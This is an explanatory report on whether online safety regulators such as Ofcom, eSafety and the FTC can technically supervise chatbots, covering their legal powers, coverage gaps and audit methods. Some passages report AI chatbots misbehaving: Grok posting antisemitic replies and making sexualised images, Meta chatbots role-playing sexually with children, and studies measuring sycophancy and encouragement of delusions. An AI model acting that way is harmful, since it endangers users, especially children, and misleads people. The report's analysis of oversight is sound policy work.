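# Do Online Safety Regulators Have the Technical Capacity to Supervise Generative AI Features?

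## The regulators, their laws and the AI features they oversee

Online safety regulators are public bodies that enforce duties on online services to protect users from illegal or harmful content and design. In Britain the regulator is Ofcom, which already oversaw broadcasting, telecoms and post when the Online Safety Act 2023 gave it this role. Australia has the eSafety Commissioner, who acts under its Online Safety Act 2021. The United States has no dedicated regulator. Its closest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act of 2022.

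All four now oversee generative AI features, meaning chatbots and generators of text, images, audio or video that companies offer to consumers inside a platform or app. Legislators wrote most of the rules for other things, such as social media posts, search results and pornography sites. The legal scholar Rei-Anderson (2026) points out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that the British Act reflects mainly pre-AI concerns, even though it passed nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT.

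### What each regulator can require

The British Act requires a company to write a risk assessment of the harms its service may cause and take proportionate steps to reduce them. Ofcom's codes of practice set out suitable steps. The duties apply to search services and to services that let users post content or interact, according to the UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer. They also apply to foreign companies whose services have many UK users, target the UK, or pose a material risk of significant harm there. A minister said the Act covers more than 100,000 services, in an answer that Parallel Parliament republished as *Internet: Safety*.

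Because these duties concern a company's systems more than any single post, Ofcom has to judge whether the systems work, and it has strong legal powers to find out. It can send an information notice, a legally binding demand for answers or documents, and fine a company for a late, incomplete or inaccurate reply, according to Ofcom's *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* (2024). Its officials can also enter and audit business premises, in some circumstances without a warrant, and require interviews with staff, according to the law firm Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom can fine a company for a breach up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can be prosecuted if they fail to ensure that the company complies with Ofcom's information requests. In extreme cases, and with a court's agreement, Ofcom can make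 payment firms, advertisers and internet providers stop dealing with a site.

eSafety relies more on questions and publicity. The Australian government has issued a set of Basic Online Safety Expectations, and these now include generative AI. Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, describe what that means in practice: companies should assess risk from design through to after release, keep unlawful material out of training data as far as is reasonably practicable, and detect and block prompts that would produce such material. eSafety can order a company to report on how it meets the Expectations, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for failing to respond, and can then publish its view of the answers. The penalty attaches to silence. A company that replies fully and admits that it falls short faces embarrassment, unless it has also breached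 one of the industry codes or standards, which eSafety can enforce through civil penalties.

The FTC has no online safety code and relies mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in nearly every kind of consumer business. Section 6(b) of the same law lets it order companies to file written reports even where it suspects no wrongdoing. It also enforces a children's privacy law that covers under-13s and, since May 2026, the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. Civil penalties, at more than $50,000 per violation, apply only when a company breaks a specific rule or an earlier order. Much of the FTC's influence therefore comes through settlements, which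 typically bind a company for 20 years.

The European Commission's strongest powers apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and Snapchat. These companies must assess "systemic risks" every year and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can demand information, inspect premises, and order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

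### What a generative AI feature consists of

A chatbot has several parts, though users see a single product. It is built around a model, a large program trained to produce text or images in response to a prompt. The company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see, and filters that screen what users type and what the model returns. It often adds a retrieval step, which fetches web pages or posts for the model to draw on. The interface determines who can see the answer. Rei-Anderson explains that providers use these outer layers, along with hidden settings and usage limits, to control what people can get out of the model.

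When a user sends a message, the service combines it with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any retrieved material, then sends it all to the model. Filters may block the message or the model's reply. All of this happens on the company's servers, so an engineer can change the feature for every user at once by rewriting one sentence of the system prompt or loosening a filter, without an app update or an announcement.

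Two incidents involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show how much a chatbot's behaviour can depend on the layers around the model. In May 2025, Grok's account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Two months later, the account posted antisemitic replies. xAI said an update to code outside the model, live for about 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. Users saw no new version of Grok on either occasion.

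Snapchat's My AI runs on models supplied by other companies. Snap, which owns the app, released My AI in 2023 using a model from OpenAI, wrote its own instructions and safeguards, and later added Google's Gemini models. The supplier can replace the model and Snap can rewrite the instructions without changing the chat window that a 13-year-old sees.

British law requires a new risk assessment before a "significant change" to a service's design or operation, and EU law requires one before the launch of a new function likely to have a critical impact on risk. The company itself makes the initial judgement about whether an edited instruction meets either test.

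### Which chatbots UK law covers

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act covers three kinds of service. User-to-user services let people share content with each other. Search services search more than one website or database. The third kind is services that publish pornography, which must use highly effective age checks. The Act applies to a chatbot that fits one of these descriptions or is part of a service that does. It does not apply if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, the chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies, and it cannot generate pornography.

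A chatbot can fall under the Act while much of its output does not. Ofcom (2026) explained this in February when it set out the limits of what it could do about Grok. Images and videos that a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally in scope only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. The duties on illegal content and children's safety do not cover a one-to-one reply that involves no search and no sharing. So a harmful My AI reply is in scope if a teenager forwards it to a friend, but probably not if it stays in the private chat.

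Lawyers disagree about the cases in between, such as bots that the platform runs itself. The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) argues that user-to-user duties apply only to user-generated content, and that the output of an account under the provider's control is not user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot writes it. On that reading, a public post from a platform's own chatbot might fall outside the duties even if millions of people can see it. But the Act also counts content that a user generates with an automated tool as user-generated, and somebody who asks a chatbot to alter a photograph looks very much like such a user.

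Some services let users design and publish AI characters for others to talk to. Ofcom told companies in a 2024 open letter that whatever these characters write is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions this, because the Online Safety Act requires that other users may encounter the content, and a private chat with a published character has only one reader.

Many offences also require a guilty state of mind, and Winston Taylor notes that the Act leaves open whether a chatbot, or the company or user behind it, can meet that requirement. If nobody has committed an offence, the content is not illegal and the illegal content duty does not apply.

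| Example | Position under the Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Image that Grok posts publicly on X at a user's request | Ofcom treats X as responsible for the risk; Winston Taylor's argument about provider-run accounts leaves some doubt |
| Private My AI reply in Snapchat | The Act covers Snapchat, but probably not the reply, unless it draws on a web search or the user shares it |
| Chatbot that answers from live web results | A search service, though Rei-Anderson doubts that the duties extend beyond material the search finds |
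| Character that one user publishes for others | Covered in Ofcom's view, doubtful in Rei-Anderson's |
| Companion chatbot that talks to one user and does not search | Outside, unless it can produce pornography |

### The gap for standalone chatbots

A standalone chatbot is offered as its own service, and its users cannot share its output with each other there. The Act partly covers many of the best-known ones, including ChatGPT, because they can search the web, but it mostly does not cover what they write without searching. Ofcom could therefore open an investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

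Parliament responded with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 248 lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit "priority offences", the serious crimes that companies must already take proactive steps against. It defines an AI service very broadly, as any internet service that can generate AI content, in whole or in part, whatever share of its content that makes up. The regulations may extend the existing risk assessment and safety duties, and Ofcom's information-gathering and enforcement powers, to these services. They may also exempt whole categories of service. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations before then.

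The UK government took a power to set the duties instead of writing them into the Act, for two reasons that bear on regulators' capacity. According to its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which accompanied the proposal in March, chatbots need tailored duties because they work differently from search engines and social networks. The memorandum adds that evidence on how effective certain measures would be was not yet available.

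The UK government opened a consultation on gaps in the laws for AI chatbots on 8 December 2026, and it closes on 26 January 2027. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), it also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The gaps will remain until new regulations take effect, and these are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

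Even then, the new power will cover only illegal content. A chatbot can produce material that endangers a child without breaking any law, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood stresses in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). Another law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, may cover some of this material, because it lets ministers restrict children's access to particular services and features. The government plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and to stop other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), it promised further regulations by July 2027.

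Rei-Anderson doubts that widening the scope of the Online Safety Act will be enough. Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of harmful content, and a user-to-user service has to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may be "disseminated". A chatbot's private reply does not spread. If regulations simply apply the existing duties to standalone chatbots, Ofcom will have legal authority over these services but poor criteria for assessing them.

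Australia and the United States set different limits from Britain on which chatbots their regulators can oversee. When eSafety sent notices to four makers of companion chatbots (bots that act as a friend, partner or character) in October 2025, it did not need to show that users could share the conversations. The FTC can pursue a standalone chatbot as readily as any other consumer product. But it enforces no standing duty on companies to assess risk in advance, so it has less to examine before something goes wrong.

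### The scale of use, and what technical capacity means

Chatbot use is already common among British children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), based on a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026, found that 81% of the children had used one in the previous six months. Just over half of these users used a chatbot for schoolwork, and 9% for company or someone to talk to, as Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports. bdnews24 (2026) adds that 35% of child users were on a chatbot daily, which works out at more than a quarter of all the children surveyed, and that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried role-play with one. Among adults, 64% had used a chatbot.

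These are reports of use, not harm, though Australian research comes a little closer to measuring harm. According to eSafety's *Talking to machines*, one in five children who had used an AI assistant or companion had experienced a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, and about a third had shared personal or sensitive information.

People who see a harmful post on a social network can complain about it, but a chatbot talks to one person in private, often for hours. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport concedes that this makes harm harder for regulators to find. A regulator that waits for complaints will miss much of it. The alternative is supervision, which means overseeing a company's compliance continuously rather than investigating once after harm occurs. Supervising a system that can change overnight requires technical capacity, which has four parts.

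First, a regulator needs technologists, employees hired for their skill in engineering, data science or machine learning. They must be able to judge whether a company's account of its filters is plausible and what to ask next.

Those specialists need testing tools. In persona testing, staff use accounts that pose as a type of user, such as a 13-year-old, and record what the service shows those accounts. This is usually black-box testing, meaning staff judge a system only by its outputs, without seeing the model, its instructions or its filters.

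Access to company information lets a regulator see what it cannot learn from a feature's outputs, including system prompts, change logs, internal test results and the company's own risk assessment. The legal powers above determine what a regulator may demand, but a notice produces useful answers only if the regulator's staff know what to ask for and can understand the reply.

The last part is institutional memory, the knowledge that stays with an organisation when staff or leaders leave. A feature's behaviour in March is hard to interpret without a record of its behaviour in January. If the one engineer who ran the January test leaves, the regulator may still have the file but no longer know how to repeat the test.

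## Four views on whether regulators are equipped

People disagree about whether online safety regulators can supervise generative AI features, and part of the disagreement is about what supervision involves. There are four main positions, and some people hold more than one. Ofcom's leaders, for example, argue both that Ofcom has roughly the capacity it needs and that the law restricts how it can use that capacity. Most of the public argument comes from Britain, where two parliamentary committees questioned Ofcom in the autumn of 2026. The witnesses mostly had social media in mind, so their few remarks about chatbots and Grok matter more here than their general complaints.

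### The capacity exists and is growing

Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in 2026, told MPs on 20 October that Ofcom was "about the right size but we will need more resources" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, transcript, 2026). Ofcom was already asking for more, particularly to enforce the government's planned ban on social media for under-16s. He rejected the charge that Ofcom had grown too big, and pointed out that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and investment firms, is much larger.

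Cheshire said Ofcom seemed slow because it had to write the rules first. It had added 450 people for online safety and spent about a year and a half on codes of practice, and until a code exists a regulator has nothing to measure a company against. He expects the next phase to be about changing what companies do. His two early examples were X, which he said had changed, and Meta, which talks to Ofcom despite having sued it three times. He also told the MPs that two Ofcom lawyers were in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He offered this as a sign that the companies take Ofcom seriously, but it also shows how heavily they can outspend it.

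Mark Bunting, who directs strategy delivery for Ofcom's online safety group, had made a more guarded version of the case a year earlier to the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs looking into the safety of politicians. He said the Act gave Ofcom "a comprehensive suite of powers", though it had yet to prove some of them in use (*Speakers Conference on the security of candidates, MPs and elections*, 2025). By then Ofcom had collected about 70 risk assessments from the services it considered most dangerous, documents that no newspaper or charity can demand. Ofcom announced in October 2026 that X had begun sending it quarterly reports on how the platform handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content. This is supervision in the full sense, although it concerns posts and not Grok.

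Ministers have sounded more confident than the regulator. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told the same group of MPs in September 2025 that the Act was "extremely permissive" in the powers it gave Ofcom. When an MP asked whether Ofcom had the resources to take on the largest technology companies, Narayan said he felt "relatively assured", citing the growth of its team and the use of automation and AI in enforcement. He later said Ofcom had "the powers and resources to enforce", according to the transcript published by Beyond the Vote. He had been in the job for two or three days, and the session was about abuse of politicians, so his remarks are weak evidence about AI.

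The government made a more specific claim during the Grok scandal. On 7 January 2026 the minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that "Ofcom has powers to tackle this" (Parallel Parliament, *Computer-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026). A week later the government promised to back Ofcom in using "the full powers that Parliament has given it" (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 14th January 2026*, 2026). Hanson was partly right, because Ofcom's powers covered X but not the standalone Grok service.

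If the capacity view is correct, the number of specialists should keep rising, and some of them should be working on AI features, not just social media. Ofcom should sometimes find a fault in a chatbot before a journalist or a charity does, and companies should fix faults after a call or an information notice, without a court case. One of Cheshire's own remarks counts against this view. Explaining why the work is hard, he asked what Grok had done in the "nudification" case, in which people used it to undress others in photographs. "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know," he said. Ofcom had the power to ask X about Grok's safeguards before the scandal, so it is hard to blame the law for this ignorance.

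### Regulators are outmatched or too slow

The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention and online safety charity, has criticised Ofcom over chatbots for longer than most. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) reports that in April 2025 its chief executive, Andy Burrows, called Ofcom's response to the risks of chatbots "muddled and confused". The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users, including children. Burrows complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's illegal content duties. If the Act had loopholes, he said, Ofcom should stop avoiding the question and explain how to close them.

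The charity later wrote to Ofcom about Meta's chatbots. Burrows said it was "shocking" that Meta's risk assessment had failed to identify the harm they could cause, according to the Molly Rose Foundation. The charge is serious because the British system relies on companies to describe their own risks, and a regulator that cannot spot a missing risk has little other information. The charity also asked why none of Ofcom's more than 40 investigations concerned a platform owned by one of the biggest technology companies. The investigation into X has partly answered this.

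The Molly Rose Foundation's other criticisms are harsher but less related to AI. In slides from April 2026, the charity concluded that Ofcom had "neither the powers nor the ambition" to deal with a different threat, after at least two deaths that followed a block on access (Molly Rose Foundation, 2026). In an opinion piece for LBC, it blamed "years of delay and inertia" on the regulator and the government, but most of all on technology companies. It added that Ofcom had signalled it might scale back one investigation, until the charity submitted evidence that scores of vulnerable people in Britain were still being harmed.

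The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the fight against serious and organised crime in Britain, wants Ofcom to use its powers more firmly. In February 2026, the NCA and senior police officers warned that generative AI image tools were among the developments giving child abusers more opportunities. In the NCA's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*, they urged "strengthened use of the powers" by Ofcom and cited its action against X as the example to follow.

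By May the National Crime Agency and the National Police Chiefs' Council had lost patience with enforcement through Ofcom, which they wrote "means investigations that may take years and fines that companies can absorb". They proposed keeping under-16s off any service with certain dangerous features, such as messages from unknown adults or the sharing of nude images, until the company removes those features. *NCA and NPCC position on under-16s’ access to online environment* names AI platforms among the services that increasingly have them. A company would lose young customers at once, instead of after years of litigation. But Ofcom would still need technical staff to check whether a feature had been removed and whether the age checks worked.

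British legislators have raised doubts about Ofcom's abilities. In 2025 Dr Rupa Huq, an MP, reminded Ofcom's officials that it began as a broadcasting regulator and told them, "I don't know how you can cope", according to the Speaker's Conference. In October 2026 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee planned to ask whether the law and the regulator could keep up with AI.

Other criticisms concern Ofcom's willingness to act. Sir Jeremy Wright, the Conservative MP who was the responsible minister when the government first proposed the law, told a House of Lords inquiry in November that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take" (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, told the same session that Ofcom had concentrated on two things the law spells out, taking down illegal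 content and checking ages. She had expected it to go further without explicit instruction. Damian Collins, a former minister who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft law, accused Ofcom of misreading the Act. He said the Act requires platforms to look for illegal content without waiting for complaints, and that Ofcom thinks it does not.

Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, also blames a lack of will. She told the Communications and Digital Committee in September that "Ofcom just has not used its teeth". She acknowledged that it had acted over Grok, but only "after the fact", and said it was not getting ahead of the AI harms children told her about. She thought ministers shared the blame, because Ofcom needs political backing to take on large American companies.

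The critics can also point to results. *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reports that Ofcom said in October 2026 that the new safety measures had not "significantly" changed how many children were suffering harm. Wright replied that harms keep multiplying, so a lack of improvement need not mean failure, and Woods thought it too early to judge a system whose enforcement had barely begun. The lack of change could equally reflect a weak regulator, a weak law or a worsening internet, and it provides very little evidence about chatbots.

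The remedy differs greatly depending on whether critics think Ofcom is unable or unwilling to act. If it were unable, it would try and fail. It would ask the wrong questions in its notices, receive answers its staff could not assess, and finish cases after companies had already replaced the feature. If it were unwilling, it would speed up as soon as ministers pushed it, with the same staff and the same law. The NCA, in its February statement, leans towards this second explanation, as do Wright and de Souza, and hiring more engineers would do little to fix that problem.

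### Law and access are the limit

Ofcom says in its guide to chatbots that it enforces "the rules Parliament passed", and its position is that those rules leave gaps. According to The Star, Bunting told MPs in April 2025 that the legal position on AI was "not entirely clear" in some areas, including chatbots. He offered to help the government and Parliament build on the law.

The Grok case is the best evidence for this view. Ofcom had the same staff and tools for X as for the standalone Grok service, and hiring more engineers would not have brought the standalone service under its jurisdiction.

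The law also limits Ofcom's speed. In written evidence to the Lords inquiry, Ofcom said its legal duties "do place constraints on the pace of our work". It must consult on its policies, base decisions on robust evidence, respect human rights law and let firms respond before it rules against them. The lawyer Graham Smith, a long-standing critic of the Act's design, quotes this passage and thinks it fair. Smith (2026) explains in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that the Act required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents, which was always likely to take years.

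Smith also defends some of the delay, because companies should be able to predict what the law requires of them. The Act therefore requires the measures in a code to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they entail in practice. This is difficult for generative AI, because a measure detailed enough to be fair may describe a filter or an instruction that the company has since rewritten. Wright sees the same problem and prefers a broad duty of care, because a list of dos and don'ts in this field goes out of date almost immediately. Hiring technologists will not settle the disagreement between Smith and Wright, which is about how much certainty companies deserve.

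Ofcom also says it cannot stop a service quickly enough. Oliver Griffiths, who runs its online safety group, explained in a letter to the Lords committee on 6 October 2026 that Ofcom must show a service is probably breaking the rules to get an interim court order against it. In practice, this takes nearly as much evidence as getting a full order. He asked for a lower threshold and suggested a new power that would let Ofcom make a company take interim action in urgent cases without going to court first. Ofcom might then be able to order a chatbot company to switch off image editing during an investigation.

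According to the same letter, Ofcom had issued 31 fines worth more than £7 million in total to 11 providers, but only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. Most of its early targets were small services based overseas, and some companies structure themselves to avoid enforcement. Ofcom expects larger firms to pay, and can pursue their British assets if they do not. The unpaid fines are therefore better evidence of how obscure websites respond to penalties than of how Snap or X would.

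Access to information is a weaker part of this argument, at least for Ofcom, which already has strong powers to demand it. Outsiders have less access. De Souza told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom had refused to show her the companies' risk assessments and had said it would try to stop her using her own legal powers to obtain them. She argued that outsiders cannot judge whether the Act works without seeing the assessments. Whatever Ofcom's legal reasons, the refusal also makes it hard for anyone to check its claims about its own capacity.

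If the law is the main limit, regulators with wider powers should do noticeably better with similar staff. Australia offers one comparison, because eSafety can already question the makers of companion chatbots. Britain will offer another once regulations extend the Act to standalone chatbots, when Ofcom's activity should rise quickly without a long period of hiring and training. If Ofcom still learns about dangerous chatbots from newspapers a year later, something other than the law was holding it back. Wright, Woods and Collins believe this is already true of social media, where the duties exist but Ofcom reads them narrowly. Cheshire has at least promised not to stop at the limits of the Act. When Ofcom reaches them, he wants it to ask what else it can do and, if necessary, request new powers.

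### Continuous technical supervision is not the job

The FTC leadership that took over in 2025 favours enforcing general consumer law case by case and leaves wider AI policy to Congress. On this view, the FTC needs to recognise when a company has deceived or unfairly harmed people and then prove it, but does not need to know how every chatbot behaves each month.

Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in January 2025, had given part of the reasoning in 2024, when he was a commissioner. He dissented when the FTC brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that the mere possibility of fraudulent use should not make a general-purpose tool illegal. In December 2025 the Commission, under his leadership, set aside its order against Rytr.

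There are good arguments for this approach. Congress told the FTC to police unfair and deceptive practices, not to approve product designs, and elected legislators are better placed than officials to decide what a chatbot may say. In an enforcement case, a real defendant can contest the agency's evidence. Bringing cases also takes less technical work than permanent monitoring, since the agency can hire experts for one product at a time and compel the documents they need.

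Court cases have also impressed people in Britain. In August 2026 a trial in the United States ended in a settlement under which Meta will introduce protections for under-18s on Facebook and Instagram. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a member of the Communications and Digital Committee, said the American courts seemed to have achieved more than the British legislation. De Souza agreed, saying, "In America, the legal system is protecting children." But the settlement covers social networks and not chatbots, and it came long after the harms that prompted the trial. Somebody will also have to check that Meta keeps its promises. A 20-year FTC settlement needs checking too, because if a company replaces its chatbot's model in the ninth year, the regulator has to work out whether the new one complies.

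The FTC has also gone beyond individual cases. In September 2025 it used its section 6(b) power to order seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Such answers can help an agency decide which cases to bring, but requiring them is also close to what eSafety does.

If case-by-case enforcement is enough, the FTC should be bringing cases over the features that do the most harm, and soon enough to matter. Companies it has not sued should change their products when a competitor settles. The agency should also be able to build a strong case about a system without a standing team that already understands it. Repeated incidents at the same company, or orders whose terms nobody checks, would count against this view.

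### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what the task requires. An FTC lawyer needs to understand one product as it was when it harmed someone, while a supervisor needs to notice when a product changes. Ofcom's task is somewhere between the two, because it judges a company's systems. Bunting told the Speaker's Conference that Ofcom would ask how a company decides what to block, and whether its method is careful enough for Ofcom to scrutinise. This takes less testing than checking every change, but Ofcom still needs people who can tell whether a method is sound or just convincingly described.

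The views also make different predictions about staff, testing, disclosure, speed, memory and the use of outsiders.

| Point | Where the views differ | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the task demands | Case-by-case enforcers want to understand one product at a time; supervisors want to follow every important change | How often a small change to a feature creates a serious new risk |
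| Staff | Cheshire thinks Ofcom is about the right size; Huq doubts that it can cope | How many specialists work on AI features, as opposed to the size of the whole organisation |
| Testing | Believers in growing capacity expect regulators to find faults themselves; critics expect journalists and charities to find them first | Who discovered the known failures, and whether regulators could reproduce them |
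| Disclosure | Ministers consider the powers ample; the Molly Rose Foundation says Meta's risk assessment missed its chatbots | Whether regulators ask for system prompts, test results and change logs, and act on the answers |
| Speed | Critics blame timidity or lack of skill; Ofcom and Smith blame consultation, evidence rules and courts | Which stages of an investigation take the longest |
| Memory | A growing regulator should get better with each case; one that relies on separate cases may have to learn afresh each time | Whether knowledge remains after specialists or leaders leave |
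| Outsiders | Case-by-case enforcers can hire experts when they need them; supervisors need help continuously | Whether outsiders can do the work without the regulator's access to company information |

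## What supervising an AI feature requires

Supervision begins when staff notice that a feature has appeared or changed. They then read the company's risk assessment, design and run tests, judge the outputs against the law and preserve the evidence. They repeat most of these steps after the next update.

### The steps and the skills they need

Changes to a chatbot can be hard for a regulator to notice, because a company can make them without changing anything users see. British law gives Ofcom some help by requiring companies to reassess their risks before making a significant change. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) defines this as a change reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users. On a large service, even a fairly minor change can qualify, though routine ones do not. Ofcom's examples include a new recommender system, the software that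 chooses which posts people see, and a change of owner, but none covers a chatbot's instructions. A company that rewrites those instructions has to work out by analogy whether the rule applies.

The rule requires companies to assess a change but not to announce it in advance. In March 2026 Ofcom (2026) complained that children widely use new AI tools without their parents knowing whether anyone has tested them, and it told the platforms most popular with children to report that they had assessed significant updates before release. By May, five of the six had agreed to notify Ofcom, a step that Ofcom (2026) acknowledged goes beyond their legal duties. X was not one of the six, so Ofcom needs some other way to learn that Grok has changed. It needs people who use the apps constantly, read release notes, and can guess from a shift in behaviour which part of the system has changed.

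Reading risk assessments takes a lot of work. Ofcom reviewed more than 100 of them in 2025, over 10,000 pages in all, and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, according to its *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). The hard part is spotting what a company has left out. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) asked companies to show why they were confident in their safety measures and to base decisions on relevant evidence. Some had rated themselves low risk without specific evidence, according to *What can we learn* by the law firm Wiggin. Ofcom wants a clear explanation from any company that treats a lack of data as evidence of no harm.

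Someone who has built or audited safety filters is best placed to read a company's risk assessment, and would ask how often a filter misses, on which prompts, and when the company last measured this. The assessment may not contain the answers. Ofcom lists product testing and external audits as "enhanced" evidence, which companies should consider only where basic evidence, such as complaints, is not enough for an accurate assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that Ofcom plans to check whether companies assess the risks before they add generative AI functions. But Ofcom collects most of these documents once a year, and a chatbot may change several times between collections.

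Designing tests takes a specialist in the harm, who knows, for example, how a depressed 14-year-old writes, and a statistician to decide how many accounts, topics and repetitions will support a conclusion. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues took 14 conversation openers about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience from an existing set of tests and had another AI model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate this simulated user against real conversations.

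Running the tests requires a software engineer, unless staff do it by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues' research assistants did by pasting each message into ChatGPT. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They opened a fresh browser for each run, switched off memory and other personalisation, and sent no more than 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' bot detection. They warn that platforms' terms of service may restrict such automation. Their accounts also had no history, whereas a chatbot may have a lot of information about a teenager who has used it for months.

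Judging the outputs takes trained reviewers and lawyers. The Online Safety Act lists more than 130 priority offences, which Ofcom groups into 18 kinds. Reviewers often disagree even about simpler questions. When Kirgis and colleagues asked two people to grade each reply for behaviours such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, the correlation between their scores was only 0.41. Since the Act concerns a company's systems, one harmful reply is not enough to decide a case, and a lawyer has to connect it to a weakness in the company's assessment or safety measures.

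Chatbots can give different answers to the same question. When Wang and colleagues put the same question to an app twice, about one time in 20 one answer was right and the other wrong. A company that retypes a regulator's prompt may well get a harmless reply, so someone with training in digital evidence should record the whole conversation, the time, the account's settings, the version of the app and the number of attempts, including those that produced nothing. The public website for the project in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) is a simple example to follow. It lists each test result with the date, the AI model and the exact version of the Wikipedia text that the researchers submitted.

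The last step, and the easiest to neglect, is repeating the tests over time, which that project also did. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with another researcher's August results for the same 14 openers and the same model name. In August the model behaved badly about ten times as often as it behaved well, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. A regulator that retests only after an announcement would miss a change like that. Regular retesting needs a data engineer to keep the prompts, grading rules and old results in a form that the next engineer can use.

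### What each kind of access can establish

A tester can reach a chatbot through the app, as users do, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model directly. A company can also give a regulator inside access to its documents or to the model itself.

| Access | What a regulator can establish | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing through the app | What a certain kind of user receives, and that a particular failure happens | Which part of the system failed, and often how rare the failure is |
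| Programmatic access through an API | How a model behaves across thousands of prompts, and how it responds to the settings the company exposes | What the app's own instructions, filters and retrieval add or remove |
| Inside access to documents and logs | Which instructions and filters were live on a given day, and what the company's own tests found | Whether the documents are complete and match the live product |
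| Inside access to the model | Dormant abilities and weaknesses that ordinary prompts rarely reveal | How people use the finished product |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box testing, in which they can only query a system and see its outputs. In early 2024, outside audits of leading commercial models relied mostly on this method. A chatbot accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. And a company that knows the test questions can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault in place.

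*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* distinguishes two kinds of fuller access. "White-box" access covers the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, details of how the company deploys the system, and internal test results. An online safety regulator will usually learn more from outside-the-box access, because much of a consumer chatbot's behaviour comes from instructions and filters that are not in the weights, and few consumer protection cases would depend on the model's internal calculations.

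*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers a good reply to Casper and colleagues. It argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that it has real advantages. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, and show how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage holds only if testers query the system that people actually use. Most evaluations use an API instead, because copying answers out of an app by hand is hard to scale when models change so often, as *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) explains in its review of tests on health questions.

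Wang and colleagues measured how much test results differ between chatbot apps and their APIs. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine standard sets of test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was largest on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better on it through the API than in the app. A regulator that tested only the API would have greatly underestimated how sycophantic the app was.

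They also tried to close the gap by adding system prompts published online, but the average difference in accuracy fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Companies do not reveal exactly which model answers each message, so some of the gap may come from different models rather than the layers around them. A regulator using only the API has the same problem.

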